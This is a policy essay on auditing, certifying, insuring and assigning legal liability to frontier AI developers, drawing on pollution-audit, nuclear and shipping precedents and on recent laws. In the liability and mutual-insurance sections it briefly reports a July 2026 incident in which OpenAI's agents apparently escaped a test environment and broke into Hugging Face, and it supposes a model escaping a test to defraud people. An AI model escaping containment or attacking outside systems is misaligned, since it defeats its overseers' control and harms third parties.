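- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
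- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned about $700.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the repeat visits found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limits. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from better auditors joining the scheme.

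Pollution also fell at the factories under the new system. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of that gap, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

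The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, but there are some clues. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. At plants under the old system, auditors were also more accurate if another of their clients had recently had a repeat visit.

### What would work with a handful of developers

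Paying auditors from a central fund should transfer easily to frontier AI. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select the assessors and pay them. Even the smallest contribution could pay for several AAL-2 audits, at $1 million or more each. The contributions would have to be compulsory, or a developer that disliked an assessor could threaten to stop paying.

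Random assignment would help less than in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms, because only a few organisations can test a frontier model. If three certifiers share five developers, each developer will soon get the same certifiers again, and a certifier may go easy on a company it hopes to work for later. Some certifiers will also lack the right skills or have a conflict of interest, so the fund could draw at random from those that qualify or choose one itself. Either method would stop a developer from choosing the most lenient certifier.

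With five developers, a 20 percent sample would mean repeating one audit a year, so the fund could afford to repeat part of every audit. But repeat checks are harder for AI than they were in Gujarat, where a repeat visit meant measuring the same chemicals at the same pipe with the same methods. A second AI auditor can rerun the tests and reread the logs, but may honestly disagree with the first about whether a safeguard is strong enough.

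For the same reason, I expect accuracy bonuses to transfer badly to judgements about safety. An auditor that earns more by agreeing with a second auditor has a reason to guess the other's conclusion, and both may then overlook the same unusual danger. A bonus is safer for facts that someone can check, such as whether the auditor found a problem the fund had planted in test records.

Nobody could repeat the experiment on frontier developers, because there are too few to divide into two groups and compare. A regulator could try it on companies that sell AI agents to businesses, since there are many more of them and an auditor's mistakes there would do less harm.

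### When a public body should do the audit

Some audits may be too sensitive for any private firm. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, mostly in the United States, in *Public vs Private Bodies*. They recorded who designed each audit, who collected the evidence and who judged it. Public bodies tended to do more of this work where the information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify, the risks were uncertain, and accidents could harm outsiders. Public bodies also did more in industries with only a few large companies.

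Government bodies are heavily involved in every stage of aviation safety audits. For the security of radio devices, by contrast, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government supervises them. There are too many kinds of radio device for officials to examine each one, and a faulty one usually does little harm.

Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies take part directly in tests that examine a model's inner workings or search for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, because the results might show an attacker how to misuse the model and the developer would have to reveal valuable secrets. Private auditors could check management and computer security, where other industries have established methods, and run simpler tests that need only an ordinary user's access. A public body would supervise these auditors, and might need hundreds of employees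 in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union.

The study describes how existing regimes divide the work but doesn't measure which prevent more accidents. Public involvement may be common in dangerous industries because it works, or because voters demand it after disasters. Public oversight can also fail. Hadfield and Clark blame the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner partly on the underfunded American aviation regulator, which had let Boeing certify much of its own work. Government inspectors had repeatedly reported the weak oversight before the crashes.

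A public auditor also depends on a government willing to hear bad news. In September 2026, President Trump dismissed warnings about the risks of AI as "hoaxes". If an American agency had found a dangerous model that month, it might have struggled to get anyone to act. Publishing the agency's main conclusions would make them harder to ignore, and private auditors with separate funding could keep working if the agency lost its budget.

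### The industry's own standards body

OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July had called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American securities industry regulates its own brokers. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need to hire leading experts and pay for large amounts of computing power.

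Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs rules but objects to letting those companies decide what the rules are and whom they protect. Cohere competes with them, so it has an interest in keeping the rules light for smaller companies.

The danger he describes is still real. A testing requirement that costs $5 million a year would take 0.01 percent of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 5 percent at one with $100 million. Large companies could even welcome the cost if it kept competitors out. They might also agree on weak standards that inconvenience none of them.

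Testing only the most powerful systems would spare most small companies, at least until their systems caught up. Fees could rise with a company's spending, as in Koivula and Tlaie's plan. Deciding who controls the certifier is harder. If developers appoint its board, they can collectively choose, pay and dismiss their own certifier, though no single developer could. Having a majority of independent directors would reduce that power, as would requiring a public authority to approve the standards.

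### Minimum rules for certifiers

Whoever appoints the certifier, a few rules would make it harder for a developer to buy a favourable result.

The developer should publish every application for a certificate, including those it withdraws or a certifier refuses. Suppose three certifiers each pass 30 percent of false claims, and their errors are independent. A developer with a false claim has a 30 percent chance of getting it past any one certifier, but a 66 percent chance of getting it past at least one if it tries all three (1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66). If it hides the refusals, an outsider who sees the certificate will think it much better evidence than it is. Certifiers should also report refusals, in case the developer doesn't.

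Certifiers should do no other paid work for the companies they assess, including consulting and helping a developer prepare for the audit. Koivula and Tlaie point out that assessors recruited from AI companies may still own shares in them, and others may hope to work for a company they are assessing. Assessors with shares should therefore work on other companies, and all assessors should have to wait a year or two before joining a developer they have assessed. These rules will make it harder to find assessors, because the field has few experts and many of them have worked at the same companies.

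Rotation should stop a certifier from becoming too comfortable with one developer, but the three-year limit in Gujarat didn't prevent false reports. Frequent rotation would also leave certifiers too little time to understand a frontier developer's systems. An AAL-3 audit lasts several years, so it would be impossible if the whole team had to leave after one year. A better rule might be to replace the lead assessor every three years and the certifier every six, with a few months of overlap so that the new team can question the old one.

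A certifier should be liable for negligence, such as signing off on tests it never ran, but not for missing a danger that a competent auditor would also have missed. It could never pay for a $100 billion catastrophe, and unlimited liability might drive away the few organisations able to do the work. A cap of perhaps twenty times the fee, backed by the certifier's own insurance, would expose it to damages of up to $20 million for a careless $1 million audit. Both the developer and the people harmed should be able to sue the certifier, because a developer that wanted a lenient audit is unlikely to complain about getting one.

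Someone independent of both the certifier and the developer should repeat part of each audit without warning. The supervisor should publish how often the repeat checks found serious errors.

The supervisor also needs penalties it is willing to use. If only two certifiers can assess frontier models, withdrawing accreditation from one would leave the other to audit every developer, so the supervisor may hesitate even after serious misconduct. It should be able to fine a certifier, bar it from certain kinds of audit, or put its work under supervision before withdrawing its accreditation. A public team that could take over unfinished audits would make withdrawal a more credible threat.

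## What a certificate counts for in law

A developer has more to lose from a withdrawn certificate if the certificate protects it in court. Lawmakers can make audits compulsory, let courts treat a certificate as evidence that the developer took reasonable care, or tell courts to presume that a certified developer did so unless someone proves otherwise. They can also create a safe harbour, which protects certified developers from certain lawsuits altogether.

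### One lawsuit under four rules

Suppose a developer holds a valid certificate for the filters on its model. A criminal buys access, bypasses the filters and uses the model to shut down a power company's network. A cold-storage warehouse loses $40 million of food in the blackout and sues the developer. Internal emails show that the developer had known about the bypass method for six weeks without blocking it.

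Under ordinary American negligence law, the warehouse must prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, that the developer was careless, and that this carelessness caused the loss. It must show that each of these is more likely true than not. The certificate bears mainly on whether the developer was careless.

| Legal effect | What the developer has to show | What the warehouse has to prove | How much the emails help the warehouse |
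|---|---|---|---|
| Required audit | To the regulator, that the audit took place | Carelessness | A lot |
| Evidence of reasonable care | That the certificate is relevant to the dispute | Carelessness, with the jury weighing the certificate against the other evidence | A lot, unless the certifier had approved such delays |
| Rebuttable presumption | That the certificate was valid and covered the model | Carelessness, with enough evidence to overcome the presumption | It depends on how much evidence the law demands |
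| Safe harbour | That the certificate was valid and the loss came from a customer's misuse | An exception, such as recklessness | Only if the delay was reckless |

Passing a compulsory audit doesn't protect the developer from the warehouse's claim. If the developer skipped the audit, it would face whatever penalty the law sets, and in many American states a jury could also treat the omission as evidence of carelessness. The warehouse would still have to show that the missing audit contributed to its loss.

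When a certificate is only evidence, its value depends on what the certifier examined, so a February audit of the filters is weak evidence about a delay in June.

A presumption of reasonable care changes less than it appears to, because the warehouse had to prove carelessness even without it. The emails might be enough if the warehouse still only has to show that carelessness was more likely than not, but they might fall short if the law requires "clear and convincing" evidence.

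Under a safe harbour, the warehouse could lose even if it proved that a careful developer would have blocked the trick in a day. It might also never see the emails, because a judge could dismiss the case before the two sides exchange internal documents.

### Ball's exchange of certification for protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary safe harbour for developers. As in Hadfield and Clark's scheme, a government body would license competing private certifiers. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) when a customer's misuse of its models caused the harm. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which promotes IVO legislation, and later advised the White House on science and technology policy.

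He would certify the whole company because developers change their models almost every week. The certifier could then examine models used only inside the company, as well as its security and research practices. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a commentary that quotes the proposal at length, explains that the certifier would audit each developer once a year. The government body would audit the certifiers and decide whether to renew their licences, but it would have no broad power to write rules.

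The protection wouldn't cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. For example, Ball thinks a developer should face a lawsuit if its model escapes from a test and defrauds people online. By that reasoning, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would fall outside the safe harbour, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test.

Ball explains why customers' misuse is different by comparing AI developers with phone companies. Fraud victims can't sue a phone company merely because the fraudster made phone calls. The comparison is weaker for the most dangerous uses of AI. An AI model might teach a user how to break into a power network, which a phone company doesn't do, and the developer can filter requests for that kind of help.

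The main objection, raised by Weil, is that protected developers will neglect any precaution their certifier doesn't require. Suppose misuse of a model has a 10 percent chance each year of causing $100 million of damage and a 1 percent chance of causing $2 billion. An extra safeguard costing $8 million would halve both chances, preventing $15 million of expected damage a year. A developer that had to pay for all the damage would buy the safeguard, but a fully protected developer probably wouldn't, because it would save nothing.

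Ball answers that protection is conditional. To be certified, a developer must meet a higher standard of care than it otherwise would. It loses protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the certifier can withdraw protection if the developer breaks its rules. The government can also revoke the licence of a certifier that ignores violations, which would end protection for every developer that certifier covered, so developers would have reason to avoid a certifier that looked likely to lose its licence.

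These conditions deter serious misconduct, but they don't restore the incentive to buy the extra safeguard, because going without it is neither reckless nor against the rules. If there are only a few certifiers, the government may also hesitate to revoke a certifier's licence, because that would remove protection from developers that had done nothing wrong.

Ball also suggests, as an option, limiting the safe harbour to accidents below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above it, developers could have either a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. With no protection, the developer in the example would buy the $8 million safeguard, because installing it would save $10 million a year. If there were a presumption that victims overcame half the time, the safeguard would save only $5 million a year, so the developer wouldn't buy it.

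*Liability for Misuse of Models* argues that such a threshold is necessary and should be much lower. It suggests starting at two or three times $23.8 million, which it gives as the median award in American tort verdicts above $10 million. That would put the threshold at about $48 million to $71 million, still too high to help the warehouse. It also proposes requiring certifiers to put up capital that could compensate victims, and developers to carry insurance.

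A broad safe harbour would reduce developers' need for liability insurance, because they don't need cover against lawsuits that can't succeed. The warehouse would have to bear its own loss or claim on its own policy. A mutual of AI developers would have little reason to charge a certified developer more for weak safeguards against misuse, since it would rarely have to pay for the resulting harm.

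### What California enacted

The governor signed California's SB 813 into law on 9 September 2026. Weil's July 2026 essay for the Institute for Law & AI describes the bill as having failed that session, but Gizmodo reported in September that it had become law, and the legislative history in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) confirms this. A Senate committee held the bill back in May 2025, but the Senate passed it in January 2026 and an Assembly committee approved it on 1 July.

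The protection from lawsuits that Weil described did fail. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarizes the bill's earlier versions. The 2025 version would have created a rebuttable presumption that a developer took reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model at the time of the injury. The bill's author removed this presumption in January 2026.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how AI auditors can qualify as IVOs. The agency must consider the auditors' technical expertise, methods, conflicts of interest and independence. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO for reasons such as false statements in an audit report or lapses in cybersecurity. Developers may pay their IVO, but the payment can't depend on the result.

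The law doesn't require developers to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that someone performed an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The developer could therefore present its audit as evidence, but the warehouse would still have the usual burden of proof. The wording refers to whether the audit took place, not whether the developer passed, so the warehouse's lawyers would want the jury to see the findings too.

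A companion law, AB 1405, regulates a wider group of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California from 1 January 2029 without registering with the same agency. A covered audit examines the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. This could include checking whether a frontier developer followed the safety framework that California requires it to publish. A voluntary test of what a model can do may fall outside the definition.

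Registration is much weaker than accreditation. To register, auditors supply their existing qualifications and a description of their services and procedures, but they don't have to pass an examination. The law requires each audit team to have the necessary skills collectively. Auditors can't assess systems they helped to build, or work for which they had significant responsibility as an employee of the company during the previous 12 months.

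Earlier versions of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so an auditor could join the developer a week after approving its controls.

The audit report must list what the auditor didn't assess and any important evidence or access it lacked. This would help an outsider judge the result, but the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the company. Auditors must keep their evidence for 10 years, which could help a victim who sues long after the audit.

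An auditor that breaks these rules can lose its registration, after a chance to correct or contest the problem, and the agency can refer it to the state's attorney general. The law sets no fine. Licensed accountants can meet the law's independence rules by following those of their own profession, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This arrangement may suit an audit of written procedures better than a test of whether a model can break into a network.

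### Connecticut's pilot and the federal bill

Nobody can yet hold a certificate under Connecticut's IVO pilot, because the relevant section does not take effect until 1 October 2027. The pilot ends on 31 March 2031. Lawmakers first put the pilot in SB 5, then replaced that section with a similar one in HB 5222.

Applicants will do much of the work of setting the safety standards that IVOs use, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's official bill analysis (2026), although Fathom describes the IVOs as checking products against standards set by the state. For each risk it wants to assess, an applicant must propose a definition of an acceptable level, ways of measuring it, and targets based on named data sources. The state's main control will therefore be choosing which applicants to approve, up to a maximum of five.

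Applicants must also explain their audit methods, plans for continued monitoring, conflict-of-interest policies and staff qualifications. Participation is voluntary for AI companies. Fathom says companies that pass will gain "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits, and Weil writes that certification would help them but not entirely shield them from liability. In the warehouse's case, the certificate would strengthen the developer's defence but wouldn't guarantee that the developer won.

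A University of Connecticut institute will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent and whether Connecticut and other states should recognise each other's certificates. Catastrophes are rare, so they will probably provide little evidence in three and a half years. The institute could learn more by comparing how often IVOs reject applicants and checking whether later tests find problems they missed. Virginia has asked a state commission to study IVOs but hasn't created its own programme.

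The federal FRONTIER Act would go further by making audits compulsory. Members of both parties introduced it in the House of Representatives in July 2026. According to Weil, it would require the largest frontier developers to retain licensed IVOs, which would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. The developers would typically choose and pay their own auditors. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

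### The White House Accord and the EU's AI Act

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. President Trump, who also signed it, called it "morally binding".

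The warehouse couldn't sue a developer merely for breaking this pledge. But it might cite the Accord as evidence of what careful developers do, because American courts often consider an industry's usual practices when deciding whether a company was careless. A developer that falsely told customers it had hired an external auditor could face a separate claim for deceiving them.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it doesn't require every developer of an advanced general-purpose model to hire an outside auditor. The voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks companies that sign it to use independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when they can't find qualified ones. The European Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

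Developers can use the code to show the Commission that they comply with the Act. Once the EU adopts formal technical standards, a developer that follows them will be presumed to meet the legal duties they cover. This presumption applies between the developer and the regulator. It doesn't establish that the developer took reasonable care if someone harmed by its model sues.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Must developers hire an outside auditor? | Sanctions |
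|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's pilot | Enacted; starts in October 2027 | No | None for developers that stay out |
| California's SB 813 | Enacted; IVO criteria due by January 2028 | No | IVOs can lose their status |
| California's AB 1405 | Enacted; auditors must register from January 2029 | No | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Yes, the largest frontier developers | None unless it becomes law |
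| White House Accord | Signed in September 2026 | Only as a voluntary pledge | None in law |
| EU AI Act | In force; fines for general-purpose models possible since August 2026 | No, though the voluntary code asks for independent evaluators | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of these measures requires developers to buy insurance, as Weil would. Lawmakers do combine certification and insurance for more familiar dangers. Connecticut's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), which created the AI pilot, also includes the state's rules for contractors who remove underground heating-oil tanks from homes. These contractors can't get a certificate of registration until they complete safety training and show that they have $1 million of liability insurance.

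## Forming and governing a mutual of AI developers

If a law required frontier developers to carry insurance, as Connecticut requires of contractors who remove oil tanks, they would struggle to buy it. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says in the Hindustan Times that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody offers it. The developers might therefore have to set up their own insurer.

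Dattani and his co-authors at AIUC want such an insurer to organise peer review of its members' incidents. After the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, engineers from other developers could have studied how OpenAI's agents left their test environment. The mutual could then have told every member to fix the same weakness. Its power to do this would depend on who belonged to it, what it insured and who controlled it.

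### Who may join

A mutual of frontier developers might start with five or six members. Most of them already cooperate in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates risk management. According to an article in Lawfare, every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to the forum, but membership is voluntary and the forum has no legal authority or government oversight.

A new member would share the cost of accidents, but it would also compete with the founders for customers and might be careless. If the law required insurance and only the mutual sold it, the founders could close a competitor down by rejecting its application. The mutual could reduce this danger by publishing its admission criteria, leaving decisions to staff who don't work for any member, and letting rejected applicants appeal to a regulator.

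A mutual could also admit developers with weaker safety practices on limited terms. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, suggests that mutuals offer basic cover to companies that meet minimum safety standards and additional layers of cover to those that exceed them. A newcomer could start with basic cover, which would bring it under the mutual's supervision early. Developers that publish their models for anyone to download may need separate terms, because they can't withdraw a model or repair its safeguards after an accident.

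Hospitals, banks and other deployers probably shouldn't join the developers' mutual. They would soon outnumber the developers, and most of their claims would concern ordinary errors. The mutual's engineers would have less time for the few companies whose mistakes could cause a catastrophe.

### Which harms to cover

Trout wants compulsory insurance to cover only specified catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, attacks with biological or chemical weapons, and harm from AI agents deployed across the economy. Commercial insurers usually exclude these risks. They are more willing to cover everyday failures, which customers also punish by switching providers.

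Studies of pollution insurance give this division some support. Trout cites research suggesting that insurance sometimes made frequent, minor pollution worse but reduced catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. One plausible reason is that inspecting a site is worth paying for when the insurer could face a very large claim, but not when the claims are small.

Trout suggests a policy limit of about $2 billion or more. That is forty times Munich Re's $50 million limit but still small compared with the catastrophes he has in mind. In the earlier example, a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and a $200 million safeguard would halve that chance. A $2 billion policy would pay out $20 million a year on average without the safeguard and $10 million with it. The insurer could therefore cut the premium by only about $10 million,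 which wouldn't persuade the developer to spend $200 million. The developer also has $20 billion of its own, so the policy would raise the money available to victims only from $20 billion to $22 billion.

A $2 billion policy could still lead an insurer to inspect the developer. People in the insurance industry told Trout that insurers give much more attention to policies above about $100 million than to smaller ones. The mutual would then have to make safeguards a condition of cover, because its discounts would be too small to persuade developers to adopt them.

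### Whether to make cover compulsory

Trout compares two laws that would force AI companies to buy insurance.

| Choice | The law Trout rejects: broad, shallow and permissive | The law he recommends: narrow, deep and restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers and deployers | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including frequent product failures | Specified catastrophes |
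| Minimum policy limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | Insurers may not exclude the specified catastrophes |
| Acceptable insurers | Any, including pure captives | Only insurers with a high financial rating, and no pure captives |

Under the broad law, he expects several commercial insurers to compete by keeping premiums low. They would make only a modest effort to understand the risk and would wait to learn more as claims came in. The largest developers would use pure captives, so the companies most able to cause a catastrophe would have no outside insurer. Allowing insurers to exclude catastrophes would remove most of the remaining outside insurance against them.

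Under the narrow law, developers might not find enough cover. From his conversations with insurers, Trout thinks a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover at steep prices, but that the market would probably fail for amounts much above $500 million. He doesn't want AI development to stop for lack of an insurer, so he would encourage the developers to form a mutual and threaten them with something worse if they didn't.

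The threat is a Joint Underwriting Association, a pool in which the government makes insurance companies cover a risk together. The developers would pay higher premiums than in a mutual and would not get the surplus back. Trout thinks the pool would also invest less in preventing accidents than a mutual would, but more than any other alternative. Either the mutual or the pool would probably have a monopoly. He counts this as an advantage, because an insurer with competitors can spend money making a customer safer and then lose that customer to a cheaper insurer.

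The plan depends on developers believing the threat. They may doubt it, because the government would have to force insurance companies to accept a risk they had refused and did nothing to create. A member of the nuclear inspectorate's advisory board warns in *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) that the American government seems to have lost its ability to intervene credibly in AI. Developers would find it harder to ignore a law that created the pool automatically after, say, eighteen months than a minister's warning.

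Voluntary membership would be easier to arrange, but members could leave over an expensive safeguard, as the owners of shade trees did in Philadelphia. Compulsory membership would prevent that, but it would also give the mutual's board much more power over members.

### Votes and seats on the board

Suppose five members pay 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent of the premiums. If votes are proportional to premiums, the two largest members have 70 percent of the votes and can together decide everything. If every member has one vote, the three smallest can outvote the two largest, which together pay more than twice as much as the other three combined.

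Neither rule would stop members from raising standards to burden smaller rivals or lowering them to suit themselves. The mutual could make standards harder to lower than to raise, for instance by requiring a majority of members, members who pay a majority of premiums, and the independent directors to approve any reduction. The independent directors should also review any increase in standards whose cost falls mainly on small members. A member under investigation shouldn't vote on its own case.

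Directors from outside the industry could hold a majority on the mutual's board. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed this for his industry-funded testing body, where independent technical experts would sit alongside a minority of representatives from industry, government and open-source developers, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. He wants developers to submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release, and wants this to become a legal requirement if the tests work. Unlike his body, a mutual would pay claims, so its members would lose money if its tests were poor.

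If members choose the independent directors, those directors may depend on the members for reappointment. A regulator or a panel of scientific bodies could instead appoint them for a single long term. Members could still decide how to invest funds and return surpluses, since the money is theirs, while the independent directors controlled safety standards, admissions and penalties.

### Inspection in the nuclear industry

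American nuclear operators use separate organisations for insurance and inspection. Their mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), pays for damage to members' plants and for replacement electricity during long shutdowns. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects the plants with teams that include engineers from other utilities, and grades each plant.

NEIL insures only utilities that belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. A utility that neglects maintenance can therefore expect a worse grade and a larger insurance bill. Its chief executive may also have to explain the grade to other chief executives, who know that another accident would damage them all. If this pressure fails, INPO can go to the utility's board and the federal regulator, as it did in the case that led to a chief executive losing his job.

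The writer in the Los Angeles Times thinks INPO works well because it helps operators learn and leaves punishment to the government. Engineers may speak more openly to an inspector who can't fine their employer. But INPO does punish operators indirectly, since its grades affect their insurance premiums. The writer also advises INPO, so this is partly an insider's view.

Nuclear operators had strong reasons to create INPO in December 1979. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* reports that public support for nuclear power fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. The blogger aashishreddy writes that operators could be charged for accidents at other companies' plants.

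An AI mutual would lack several things that made this arrangement work. Most American utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly, so a visiting engineer from another utility wasn't a competitor. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic could learn how to improve OpenAI's next model. The Los Angeles Times writer doubts that developers would lend their best staff or risk their secrets, and suggests recruiting engineers who care about AI safety and paying them well. These engineers would need to be skilled, because a reviewer who doesn't know what to look for may give everyone false reassurance.

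Nuclear material is also easier to count than algorithms, and a power plant is harder to hide than a copy of a model. An AI inspector would first have to establish which models the developer has, using compute records like those discussed earlier, whereas an INPO inspector already knows where every reactor is.

NEIL pays when a member's own plant breaks, whoever was at fault, so it saves money whenever a plant becomes safer. The proposed AI mutual would instead mainly pay outsiders who could show that a member was legally responsible. The nuclear industry's main insurer for such liability claims is American Nuclear Insurers, which is not a mutual.

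INPO's reports are also largely secret. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the nuclear regulator could withhold them from the public. Secrecy encourages frankness, but a mutual that kept its reports secret would do little to make a developer's safety claims credible to customers. A mutual could instead publish each member's grade and any unresolved serious fault while keeping the technical details private.

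### Ship insurance that depends on a certificate

An AI mutual would more closely resemble shipowners' mutuals, known as Protection and Indemnity (P&I) clubs, because these insure against claims by outsiders. They cover liabilities such as oil pollution and injuries to crew. About a dozen clubs insure most of the world's merchant ships and share their largest claims.

The clubs rely on classification societies, which are private bodies that set technical standards for ships and certify that they meet them. Under a typical club's rules, cover depends on the certificate in this way:

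1. The owner gets a certificate from a classification society that the club accepts.
2. The society inspects the ship at regular intervals, and the owner must tell it about any damage in between.
3. If the society finds a fault, it orders repairs by a certain date.
4. The owner must let the club see the society's records.
5. If the owner misses the date or loses the certificate, the club can refuse claims that arise afterwards.

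An AI mutual could make a developer's cover depend on a certificate for its model's safeguards. A developer that loosened a filter would have to tell the certifier, and would lose its cover if it released the changed model without a new check.

But the shipowner usually chooses and pays the classification society. The tanker Erika broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and polluted a long stretch of the French coast. French courts later convicted the Italian society RINA of negligence for renewing the ship's certificate despite serious corrosion. The tanker Prestige sank off Spain in 2002 with a valid certificate from the American Bureau of Shipping. Spain sued the society for about $1 billion and lost, because American courts found no evidence that it had been reckless.

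Clubs also send their own surveyors to some ships, especially old ones, so they don't depend entirely on the societies. An AI mutual should do this too. It could accept outside certificates for routine matters, but for the most dangerous abilities it could also choose an inspector itself and compare that inspector's report with the outside certifier's.

The Prestige case exposed another weakness of P&I clubs, which traditionally promise to reimburse the owner for compensation it has already paid. An owner that goes bankrupt may pay nothing, and the club can then argue that it owes nothing either. International treaties let victims of oil spills claim directly from the insurer, but only up to a limit, and Spain spent many years in court trying to get more from the ship's club. The contract for an AI mutual should let victims claim directly from the mutual, since it exists mainly to cover catastrophes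 that bankrupt the developer.

### Surcharges and expulsion

A surcharge works only if it costs more than the safeguard it is meant to enforce. A developer that saves $200 million a year by switching off a monitoring system won't switch it back on to avoid a $20 million surcharge. The mutual could give the developer 30 days to restore the system, then impose a surcharge larger than the developer's savings and raise it each month.

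If that failed, the mutual could refuse to insure a particular model. This is better than expelling the developer, because its other models would stay under supervision and people harmed by them could still claim compensation.

Expelling a member would be awkward in a mutual of five. The other members would lose a large share of the premiums but might win the expelled company's customers, so they shouldn't decide the case. An independent panel could hear it, with a right of appeal to a regulator.

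The effect of expulsion would also depend on the law. If cover were voluntary, an expelled developer could carry on without insurance or inspectors. If cover were compulsory and the mutual were the only insurer, expulsion would shut the developer down, so the panel might be too afraid to order it. The compulsory pool that Trout proposes as a threat could help by selling cover to expelled developers at a much higher price. Developers would still fear expulsion, but the panel could order it without shutting them down.

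### Do mutuals make their members safer?

Trout finds that the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer nearly all involve mutuals. He gives three explanations: members get back the money that safety research saves, they put pressure on one another, and they understand one another's risks well enough to price them and notice fraud.

Several large American law firms founded a mutual in 1979 to insure against malpractice claims, and others have since joined it or similar groups. These mutuals advise members on preventing mistakes and ask for confidential information about how each firm manages risk. Friedman points out that the firms compete fiercely and could buy commercial insurance instead. Their example weakens the objection that AI developers are too competitive to share an insurer.

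If law firms in a mutual have fewer claims than other firms, that doesn't show that membership makes a firm more careful. A firm that already checks its work has more reason to join a mutual that inspects members, and the mutual can turn away firms that look careless. Suppose careful firms each have two claims a year and careless ones have six, and all the careful firms join but none of the careless ones do. Members will then have a third as many claims per firm as non-members, even if joining doesn't change how they work.

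Government rules may explain some of the other improvements. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear regulator tightened its rules while INPO was starting its inspections. In shipping, governments inspected foreign ships in their ports and required oil tankers to have double hulls. The mutuals and the regulators were active in the same decades, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

Specialisation may also matter more than who owns the insurer. One of Trout's examples, American Nuclear Insurers, belongs to commercial insurance companies, but it employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and uses the findings to set each plant's premium. Trout also cites evidence from Swiss housing insurance that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses, which concerns market structure rather than mutual ownership. Governments should therefore seriously consider the compulsory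 pool as an option, not only as a threat. A pool with good engineers could do much of what people want from a mutual without being owned by the companies it inspects.

### Making rivals pay for a bankrupt developer

Under Friedman's "shared residual liability", which doesn't require a mutual, the developer that caused a catastrophe would pay first. The other frontier developers would cover whatever it couldn't pay, each in proportion to its own riskiness. He models this on the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails.

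In the running example, the developer pays its $20 billion and leaves $80 billion unpaid. If four rivals share this equally, each owes $20 billion. If each of them also has $20 billion in assets, the accident bankrupts the whole industry. A law could cap what each rival owes, but a low cap would leave victims unpaid and give rivals less reason to prevent the accident.

Without a cap, each rival faces an average cost of $200 million a year from this one developer. The $200 million safeguard would save the developer and each rival $100 million, so none of the five would buy it alone. If they split the bill, each would pay $40 million to save $100 million.

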